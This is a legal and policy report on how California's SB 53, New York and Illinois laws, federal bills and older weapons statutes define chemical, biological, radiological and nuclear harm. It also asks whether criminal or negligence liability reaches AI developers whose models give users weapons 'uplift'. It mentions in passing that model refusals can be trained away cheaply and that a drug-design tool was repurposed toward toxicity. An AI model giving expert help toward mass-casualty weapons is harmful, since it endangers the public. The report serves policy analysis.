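# Bioweapons assistance from AI as a legal trigger: how statutes define weapons of mass destruction harms

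## What does it mean for weapons assistance by AI to trigger a legal duty?

Several laws place duties on AI companies because a model might help someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Biological weapons spread disease or toxins that living things produce, and radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. California enacted the first of three such state laws, SB 53, in September 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition of the risk as "virtually identical" to the other two. The European Union regulates a related category of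 risk, and bills before the US Congress would add a federal version.

Under the state laws, computing power and revenue determine which companies have duties, and weapons assistance is what those companies have to test for, write up and report on. The duties apply even if nobody has shown that a company's model knows anything about weapons. AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and a "frontier developer" as a company that trains one. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

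### Uplift, and two kinds of model

Researchers call the help that matters "uplift", meaning how much a model increases a person's ability to do a task, here making or using a weapon, beyond a baseline. The baseline is what the same person could have done without the model, for example with a search engine or a university library. If a chatbot repeats a page from a standard textbook, its uplift over the library is close to zero, even if the page is alarming. The uplift may be large if the chatbot finds a mistake in a failed experiment that the person would never have found alone, even if no single sentence of its answer is secret.

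This idea reached the California legislature through an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to that already posed by earlier technologies such as search engines. Marginal risk is the added risk to the public that results from uplift. This focus on added risk also explains why the state laws exclude information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere.

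Two kinds of AI raise concerns about bioweapons assistance. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. They would probably help with explanation, planning and troubleshooting, and beginners can use them. Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design molecules. Their output usually means little to someone without scientific training, so they probably help scientists most.

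The state laws cover general-purpose models. SB 53 applies only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A tool that takes in and produces only biological sequences would probably not qualify, though a regulator might argue that genomes from across the living world are a broad data set. Even if the tool did qualify, the law would cover it only if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

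The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which explains the bill to committee members, illustrates the risk of chemical weapons with a drug-design system that researchers altered in 2022 to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. The system generated 40,000 candidate chemical agents within six hours. It was a specialised tool, and the bill then before the committee would almost certainly not have covered it.

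### Four jobs for one definition

A law can use a definition of weapons harm for four purposes, and wording that suits one may work badly for another.

A model's ability to assist with weapons can determine who falls under the law. A legislature could regulate any model able to help with a CBRN weapon, but a company would then have to build and test its model before it knew whether the law applied, and outsiders could not easily check the answer. California's legislators ordered the state's Department of Technology to review the coverage definitions in their law every year, and to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the question is, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. A count of computing operations meets all of these criteria fairly well, while a judgement about weapons capability meets them poorly. Bommasani and colleagues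 conceded that such thresholds are "often imperfect" but defended them as necessary.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, comes closest to using a weapons definition to decide which companies the law covers. It would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending. The official would have to set them so that the Act covers developers whose activities present "catastrophic risk", a term that includes weapons assistance, and excludes other developers. Weapons assistance would therefore affect coverage indirectly, through the thresholds. The official could release companies from the Act by raising a threshold, but could not lower one to bring in a small company with a dangerous model.

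That small company is also a gap in the existing state laws. A start-up that trains a model with a tenth of the threshold computing power owes nothing under SB 53, even if the model gives excellent help with a weapon. Yet if a company with revenue of $600 million trains a model above the threshold that is very poor at biology, it owes the full set of duties, including an account of how it assesses weapons risk. In their findings, in AGORA's copy, California's legislators concede that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for further legislation. Coverage will widen in the meantime because more models will cross the computing threshold, which has little to do with weapons. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety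 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, while analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

The second function of the weapons wording, and its main one in the state laws, is to determine what risks a developer must assess and disclose. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it sets and tests the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. For weapons, this means a company must explain how it would recognise a model that gives dangerous help, and what its assessment found. It does not have to meet an outside safety standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether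 and how" they assess and manage these risks. SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

Incident reporting is the third job. A frontier developer must report certain events to California's Office of Emergency Services, including harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. If a model gave expert help with a biological weapon and people died in the attack, the developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. The deadline is 72 hours in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amends that state's law, and in a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates final enactment. Because this category requires harm, the developer would probably have nothing to report under it if the police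 arrested the plotters before they released anything, even if its logs showed months of assistance.

Finally, a definition can determine when an authority may stop a model. SB 53 relies on transparency, so the clearest examples are proposals. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The act is still a bill, and in late November 2026 the House was rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security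 order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

Vague wording causes fewer problems when a company writes its own framework than when the government halts a product. The company can decide what "foreseeable and material risk" means, publish its interpretation and proceed. If a Commerce Secretary halted a product based on the same phrase, the FRONTIER Act would put the burden of justifying the order on the Secretary at an expedited hearing, and the dispute could then go to court.

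### The parts of a definition

The three state laws define catastrophic risk with the same building blocks. Each block raises its own question for whoever has to apply it.

| Part | Wording in the state laws, shortened | What someone applying it must settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of weapon | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | What counts as one, since the definitions go no further |
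| Kind of help | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing it | Which expert sets the level, and whether early planning belongs to "creation" |
| Causal link | The developer's activity "will materially contribute" to the harm | How much of the harm has to trace back to the model |
| Size of harm | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | How to forecast the scale of an attack that has not happened |
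| Exclusions | Chiefly information already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model | Whether advice tailored to one user's problem is the same information as a published paper |

All of this depends on a judgement about likelihood, because the risk must be "foreseeable and material". Every part of the definition must also be met. If a model gave a poisoner expert and decisive help in injuring ten people, the harm would still be too small to qualify unless the property damage was enormous.

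The "expert-level" requirement and the public-information exclusion are easy to confuse. The first concerns the quality of the help, and the second concerns whether it goes beyond what is already public. An expert summary of published work can meet the first and still be ruled out by the second. Drafters can also merge the two, as the FRONTIER Act does by referring to assistance "that is not publicly available" instead of expert-level assistance (it also adds cyber weapons to the list). Under that wording, a fairly elementary tip would count if nobody could find it elsewhere, but a brilliant tutorial on open literature would not. The choice of wording therefore changes which test results a developer would need to look at.

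### Why biological weapons became the leading case

The definitions name four types of weapon, but the argument for passing the laws was mostly about biological weapons. SB 53's findings list AI-enabled hacking, "biological attacks" and loss of control as the catastrophic risks of concern, and do not mention chemical or nuclear weapons.

AI assistance with bioweapons can trigger a legal duty partly because of the possible casualties. Some biological agents are contagious, so the harm can spread beyond the people present at the release, and a single incident could far exceed a 50-person threshold. Such attacks are rare, however. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a medical-journal study in which biological agents account for 0.02% of historical terrorist attacks.

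How reassuring that figure is depends on why it is so low. A well-informed chatbot changes little if few people have ever wanted to use biological weapons, or if laboratory skill and materials defeat nearly everyone who tries, but it could change a lot if the main obstacle has been knowledge. In a June 2026 open letter to Congress, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI and their co-signatories saw a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". They asked Congress to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Such a control on materials makes most sense for people who expect the knowledge barrier to weaken and want another one to hold. The worry applies less to nuclear weapons, because governments guard the fissile material closely and instructions are of little use without it.

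California's legislators had limited evidence that chatbots make bioweapons easier to develop. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an MIT classroom exercise in which students explored whether chatbots could help untrained people work towards a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had obtained help that the committee considered worrying, and the committee concluded that language models could make sensitive knowledge easier to acquire. But its account mentions no comparison group using only a search engine, so the exercise as described doesn't show how much the chatbots added. The exercise also produced only text.

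The developers' own warnings probably mattered more. Bommasani and colleagues collected several from the first half of 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Companies rarely supply so much of the case for their own regulation, and Anthropic also supported SB 53.

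However, these warnings are mostly companies' assessments of their own products, which limits their value as evidence. The virology result also compares a model with experts, whereas measuring uplift means comparing what a person can do with and without the model. The California group relied on a review by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which placed AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. Expert predictions of when risks in that class would materialise ranged from within months to decades away. The California group concluded that the state should adopt policies that make companies produce better evidence, which largely explains why the duties in SB 53 are mostly to assess, publish and report.

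## How did the law define weapons of mass destruction before AI, and does it reach AI developers?

The state AI laws leave the phrase "chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon" undefined, but older treaties and criminal laws define these weapons at length. Those definitions mostly depend on what someone intends to do with a substance, whether the substance is on a list of dangerous ones, or how many people a device could hurt. The choice of test matters because most of the materials have innocent uses. Hospital laboratories grow pathogens to diagnose patients, and factories handle poisons by the tonne.

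### Definitions by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents based on their purpose. Under Article I, member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The article names no organisms, and arms-control lawyers call this purpose-based approach the general-purpose criterion. It works well as science advances because the ban covers any newly engineered organism that lacks a peaceful justification. However, nobody can tell whether a vial is a weapon by examining the vial alone.

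The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines weapons by purpose. Its Article II, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) reproduces, treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Many household chemicals fit that definition, so whether a chemical counts as a weapon usually depends on the exception, which covers industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes. The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the peaceful purpose, so inspectors can check those instead of relying only on the owner's word.

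Treaties bind governments, so the US Congress had to pass criminal laws for individuals. It first did so for biological weapons in the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, which also disclaims any intent to restrict peaceful research. The main crime is now in section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013). The section applies to anyone who "knowingly" develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires, retains or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", and it sets a maximum sentence of life in prison.

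Congress added a lesser crime in 2001, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. It covers knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies in the circumstances. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The provision helps prosecutors who find an alarming collection but no plan of attack.

Section 229, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities*, is the equivalent for chemical weapons, and it uses the treaty's definition almost word for word. The chapter's *Definitions* also cover munitions and devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, and the equipment for using them.

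### Lists, effects and mixtures of the two

A list is much easier to apply, because a prosecutor has to identify the agent and check the paperwork but does not have to prove a plan to cause harm. The US select agent rules, which mainly work as a licensing system for laboratories, name the agents and toxins they cover, and several crimes in section 175b of the U.S. Code depend on that list. Anyone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison, even if they mean no harm. Some people, including fugitives and those with serious criminal convictions, may not possess one at all.

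Regulators can only list agents they know about, so a list might omit a newly designed one. Congress created a separate crime covering the smallpox virus, an especially feared agent, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. That law's definition of the virus includes close genetic derivatives.

Section 2302 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions*, is part of a 1996 law on preparing for terrorist attacks, and it defines weapons of mass destruction by their effects instead. The term covers any weapon or device that is intended, or has the capability, to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" through toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation. Congress didn't specify how many people that is. The omission probably does little harm in a law about federal planning and support for emergency services, but it would be a serious problem in a criminal statute because defendants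 couldn't tell how many casualties the definition required. The state AI laws at least set a threshold of 50 casualties.

The main federal law against using a weapon of mass destruction sets no minimum scale. Section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes anyone who uses such a weapon without lawful authority, or who threatens, attempts or conspires to use one. The term includes any "destructive device", any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin, weapons designed to release dangerous radiation, and weapons meant to kill or seriously injure with poisonous chemicals. *Use of weapons of mass destruction*, a guide by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, notes that destructive devices include ordinary bombs. That is why prosecutors could charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction.

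Congress has also changed the definition over time. From 1998 to 2004, the federal crime of using a weapon of mass destruction, section 2332a, excluded chemical weapons as section 229 defines them, so it covered homemade bombs but not nerve gas.

California's definition, in Penal Code section 11417 (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack), combines all of these techniques. It lists chemical warfare agents by name and adds "any analog of these agents". An aircraft, vessel or vehicle counts if someone uses it intending to cause widespread death or serious injury by fire, explosion or the release of a dangerous agent. Industrial chemicals count if someone knowingly releases them to cause harm and puts people or animals at risk of serious injury.

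As a result, the same act can involve a weapon of mass destruction under one text but not another. The table applies five of these texts to four invented cases. Section 2302 creates no crime, so its column shows only whether each case meets the definition.

| Case | Section 175 (purpose) | Section 175b (list) | Section 2332a | Section 2302 (effect) | California section 11417 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
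| A pipe bomb injures three people in a shop | No | No | Yes, given a link to interstate commerce | No | Probably not |
| A truck bomb explodes outside a full stadium | No | No | Yes, given the same link | No, because it spreads no poison, disease or radiation | Yes, if the bomber meant to cause widespread harm |
| A scientist keeps a listed pathogen for honest research but never registers | No | Yes | No | No | Possibly, because the research exemption assumes any required registration |
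| A plotter grows an unlisted pathogen for an attack, and the police arrest him before he releases it | Yes | No | Yes, if he got far enough for an attempt | Only if he already had a weapon or device | Probably, if he had prepared it for use as a weapon |

The truck bomb might kill hundreds of people, but it would fall outside section 2302 and, on any ordinary reading, outside the CBRN part of the state AI laws. The scientist commits a federal crime despite having no wish to hurt anyone.

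### Bond and the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon"

Broad definitions based on purpose depend on prosecutors using them sensibly. *Bond* reached the Supreme Court because prosecutors had used one against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist who had discovered that her husband was the father of her closest friend's unborn child. Over several months, Bond went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend noticed the chemicals almost every time and suffered one minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

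Federal prosecutors charged Bond with two counts of mail theft and two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. The prosecutors had a good case under the wording of section 229, because the chemicals could harm people and taking revenge on a friend is not a peaceful purpose.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that section 229 did not cover what Bond had done. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on federalism. States normally punish local crimes, so the Court expects Congress to be clear when it wants federal law to take over, and a definition this broad was not a clear statement. Under the government's reading, even a parent who thought about poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar would have been a criminal. Roberts also considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", which he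 said depends on both the substance and the circumstances of its use. No ordinary speaker, he reasoned, would apply the phrase to Bond's feud.

The ruling left the law's main uses intact. The Court noted that the few earlier prosecutions had mostly involved terrorist plots or very dangerous substances, including one against a defendant who had enough poison to kill 450 people. It also accepted that Bond's chemicals could be chemical weapons if used in a mass attack.

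Three justices agreed that Bond should win but objected to the reasoning. Justice Scalia called it "result-driven antitextualism", according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, and would have held section 229 unconstitutional. He had a point about method, because when Congress defines a term, readers expect the definition to control, but after *Bond* they must also ask whether a case fits the term's ordinary meaning.

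California's definition might well have covered Bond's conduct. At least one of her chemicals had ordinary commercial uses, she meant to cause harm, and a prosecutor could argue that she had put her friend at risk of serious injury. If so, her act would be "use of a weapon of mass destruction" under state law, even though six justices would not call it a chemical weapons offence under federal law.

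The AI statutes give no definition of a CBRN weapon that could conflict with its ordinary meaning, so a court would probably start from a common-sense reading like Roberts's in *Bond*, although state courts don't have to follow him when they interpret state law. The 50-casualty threshold would exclude cases like Bond's anyway. Harder cases include a plan to release an industrial chemical in a crowded building, where the chemical is an everyday product but the circumstances would probably make it a weapon.

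### Would a weapons crime reach the company behind the model?

If a chatbot gives a user expert help with a biological weapon and people die in the attack, the user's guilt is straightforward. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that help from an AI system doesn't change the analysis of the user's crime, just as help from a human accomplice wouldn't.

Sections 175 and 229 are much harder to apply to the company because they are mostly about physical things. The company has not grown or stored a pathogen, and the weights of a model (the numbers that training produces) are not a biological agent or a toxin. That leaves the clauses on assistance, which differ in wording. The clause in section 229 covers anyone who knowingly assists or induces "in any way, any person" to commit the chemical weapons crime, while the one in section 175 covers only someone who knowingly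 assists "a foreign state or any organization", a limit that the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* also describes.

Unlike the assistance clause for chemical weapons, the one for biological weapons does not, as written, cover help to a lone attacker. This gap matters because much of the concern about AI is that it might help a single untrained person with a pathogen. Prosecutors could instead use the general federal aiding and abetting law, which applies to nearly every federal crime but requires more proof of intent.

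Knowledge is the larger obstacle under both clauses. To act knowingly, a defendant must be aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, but need not know that it is illegal. A prosecutor would normally have to show that someone at the company knew what the particular user was doing. It would not normally be enough that a company with hundreds of millions of users can be fairly sure a few of them plan to do serious harm. Wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding learning the truth, can substitute for knowledge. A company that switched off its misuse monitoring to avoid finding out about weapons requests would therefore run a real risk of being treated as if it knew.

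Aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act to further the crime and the purpose of seeing it succeed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case under an anti-terrorism law, the Supreme Court held that offering a generic service that terrorists later misuse was not enough. Just Security sets out how the difference has worked in practice by comparing two prosecutions:

- Backpage, a classified advertising site, had employees who edited prostitution adverts to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others.
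- FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated them like any other customer. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

An AI developer looks more like FedEx than Backpage because it offers one general service to everybody. But Backpage lost partly because its help was so detailed and specific to the crime, and a chatbot's help can be just as detailed. FedEx gave no advice on running an illegal pharmacy. However, Backpage's employees chose to give their help, while no employee of an AI company chooses a particular answer. Courts have not yet decided how much this difference matters.

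Federal prosecutors have shown little interest in testing whether laws on weapons of mass destruction reach AI developers. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent generally should not be responsible for other people's misuse of those tools. He was talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but added that the law is "technology neutral".

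California law has a similar starting point. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), which Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* discusses, a man ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. His knowledge was not enough to make him part of their crime, but the court suggested that knowledge might count for more if the customers were committing serious felonies. A biological attack would be such a felony, so a company that knew about a specific plot and kept answering the plotter's questions could not rely much on *Lauria*.

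### Laws about instructions

Some federal laws apply to information as well as objects, which brings them closer to what a chatbot does. Section 842(p) of title 18 makes it a crime to teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information on how to do so. It uses section 2332a's broad definition of a weapon of mass destruction, which includes ordinary bombs. The offender must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or give it to a particular person knowing that this person intends to use it that way.

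A developer lacks the intent for the first version. The second is harder to rule out, because companies monitor accounts and sometimes discover what a user wants. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had flagged the account of the alleged gunman in a Canadian mass shooting but did not alert the police. Section 842(p) would not punish a company for failing to alert the police. But if an employee concluded that a user was planning a biological attack and left the account open, the company might have the required knowledge each time its model gave another answer about the weapon.

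Section 2339A, on material support for terrorism, resembles the AI laws more closely. It applies to anyone who provides support or resources knowing or intending that someone will use them to prepare or carry out any of a list of crimes, including those in sections 175, 229 and 2332a. Support includes "expert advice or assistance", which the statute defines as advice or assistance drawing on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. That is nearly the same as the "expert-level assistance" in the state AI laws. The main difference is that a prosecutor under section 2339A has to show that the company knew or intended that its help would be used for one of these crimes, while the AI laws require a developer to consider whether its model could give such help to anyone.

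Nuclear weapons are a special case because the Atomic Energy Act controls the information itself. It treats data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. The government has long argued that this applies even to ideas private citizens work out for themselves, which is why lawyers call such data "born secret". It is a crime to communicate it with intent to harm the United States or benefit a foreign nation, and a lesser crime to do so with reason to believe that it will have that result. "Reason to believe" is much easier to prove than intent. If a model worked out a secret design feature and told a user, a prosecutor could argue that its developer should have foreseen this. No court has ruled on such a case. Biology has no comparable general rule that makes information secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

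Any law against giving instructions can also be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects speech. The best-known test of the Atomic Energy Act was *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews, but the judge found important ideas in the article that he could not find in public material. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the ban was lawful, so the case is weak authority. It still illustrates a problem with the public-information exclusion in the AI laws, because someone who assembles scattered public facts may produce something that was not public before.

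In the civil case *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The court held that free speech does not protect a publisher that intends to help people commit murder. But the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the manual. An AI company would not concede this, and it could point to its safeguards and to its terms of use, which forbid weapons work.

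It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that they were. If courts hold that the answers are not speech, *Rice* will matter less and legislatures will have more freedom to regulate them.

### Recklessness and the Florida investigation

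State homicide laws can punish recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, as well as knowing or intentional killing. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew the fuel-tank design was dangerous and kept it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and charged the backup driver instead.

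The warnings were much more specific in a recklessness case that succeeded. Marjorie Knoller, a Californian, ignored about 30 incidents in which her two large dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs, before they killed a neighbour. Just Security suggests that a developer might face similar exposure if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was helping with specific, imminent and serious harm, and still refused to add feasible and widely recognised safeguards. Awareness of a general risk probably would not be enough. On that view, a company would not establish its own recklessness merely by publishing a warning that its models may soon help novices with biological threats, though a prosecutor would certainly quote the warning.

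Florida is testing these limits in a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened the investigation in April 2026 because the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, called it one of the first public attempts by a US state to explore whether a developer is criminally responsible for a user's violence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a "general-purpose tool" and is not responsible for the crime. The FedEx case would suggest roughly the same conclusion.

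Uthmeier wants to know "how aware" OpenAI's executives were and how they designed the product, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). In September he called for a new law. CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that it would make any company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. He had not yet drafted the text. As described, the proposal seems to drop the requirement that the company itself had knowledge, and it is hard to see why he would need that change if existing law clearly covered OpenAI.

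Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* supports the change, arguing that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can support an order to withdraw a model. The objection is that criminal law usually punishes only people who chose to do wrong, so convicting a company because a stranger misused its product would be a large exception. The threat of prosecution might also push developers to withdraw useful scientific help from everyone.

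### What negligence law might add

Victims can also sue the company for negligence without having to prove that it knew about the attacker. They must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury in a way the law recognises. A successful suit leads to damages rather than prison, and the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case.

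Negligence claims against the company are difficult because a criminal, not the company, directly harms the victim. Most American courts allow claims for negligently enabling someone else's wrongdoing if a reasonable company would have foreseen it, but some require the wrongdoing to have been especially foreseeable. Abungu (2026), a legal scholar at Cambridge, proposes that courts use clear general rules that favour plaintiffs to decide whether AI developers owe a duty. Courts would then limit liability by closely examining whether the company was careless and whether the harm was too remote. This approach would suit a bioweapons case. Developers publicly warn about this danger, so it seems odd to let them argue that they owed nobody any care, and the main dispute would be about whether their safeguards were good enough.

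Causation could still defeat the claim. The plaintiff would usually have to show that, without the company's carelessness, the attack would not have happened or would have done less harm. This is close to asking how much uplift the model gave one particular attacker, after the attack has happened. If the attacker was a trained microbiologist with a good library, the company would argue that he would have succeeded without the model. Chat logs would help the plaintiff, since they might show where the attacker was stuck and whether the model's answer helped him continue.

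Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest recent defence of negligence. He argues that the flexibility of negligence suits models with many uses, and that it accounts for their benefits to the wider public better than stricter rules would. He would also let a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behaviour is closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. A chatbot that coached someone through making a weapon might qualify, since a human who knowingly did the same would be an accomplice.

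Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, prefers strict liability, under which developers would pay for the damage however careful they had been. He compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to argue about whether the safeguards were reasonable. However, neither rule works well if the harm is large enough, because a company can't pay more than it owns. An engineered epidemic could cause losses far beyond the value of any developer, which would then face the same bankruptcy whether the attack killed ten thousand people or a million.

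Ramakrishnan's most important criticism is that the prospect of lawsuits in general discourages companies from investigating whether their models can help with weapons, because investigating creates evidence that plaintiffs can later use against them. Yet society currently depends on these companies to discover the risks. He concludes that liability after the event is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks in advance.

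### The gap that AI statutes try to fill

A developer that neither knows about a user's plan nor wants it to succeed is mostly outside the criminal law, even if its model gave the decisive help. It may be liable in negligence, but only after people have been hurt. The rules also give it a reason not to examine its own product too closely.

Laws such as SB 53 require AI developers to assess and disclose weapons risk before anyone attacks, which reduces the advantage of not investigating it. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would now have to break the law or write a misleadingly thin assessment.

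These statutes do not change the older weapons crimes. SB 53 does not make it an offence for a model to give weapons advice, and a company could publish an honest assessment and release the model, and someone could still use it in an attack. Relatives of the dead would then have to rely on tort law, perhaps using the company's assessment as evidence of what it had foreseen. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have linked prevention and liability more closely. Lawfare quotes a version of the bill that referred to a developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling a critical harm".

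## How did the first AI orders and bills define weapons harm?

The wording in the current state laws took about two years to develop. In 2023, federal drafters defined the danger by what a model could do, but by September 2025 California's drafters were defining it by how many people a model might help kill or injure. The duties also changed. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, while its successor, SB 53, requires companies to publish summaries of their own risk assessments.

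### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created a category called the "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). A model in this category had to be trained on broad data, be usable in many contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's first example of such a task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use a CBRN weapon.

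This is close to the idea of uplift, because lowering a barrier implies a comparison with before. The order did not say whether to compare the model with a search engine, a textbook or a human tutor. Its example also focused on beginners, so a model that helped only trained virologists would not have fitted it, although such a model might still have qualified because the list of examples was open-ended. The state laws' phrase, "expert-level assistance", could by contrast cover help to a professional. The order's definition set no casualty threshold and required no causal link to an attack.

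The order's definition included models with safeguards, so a company could not avoid it by training its model to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) explained that the order covered models that were easy to modify because someone can train away a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars. This concern applies mainly to models whose weights anyone can download.

Because a company cannot test a model's abilities before training it, the order applied its reporting duties to "potential" dual-use foundation models and required the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions. Until the department did so, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training used mainly biological sequence data. The lower threshold could have covered biological design tools that the state laws would probably miss. Such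 tools may have far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters required by the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. But the interim rule applied to "any model" above the threshold, so their developers would have had to report anyway.

Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of red-team tests, in which people look for dangerous behaviour in a system. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance on testing, they had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a system lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. That interim instruction didn't mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered only tests that companies had chosen to run, so a company that hadn't tested for this risk had no results to report.

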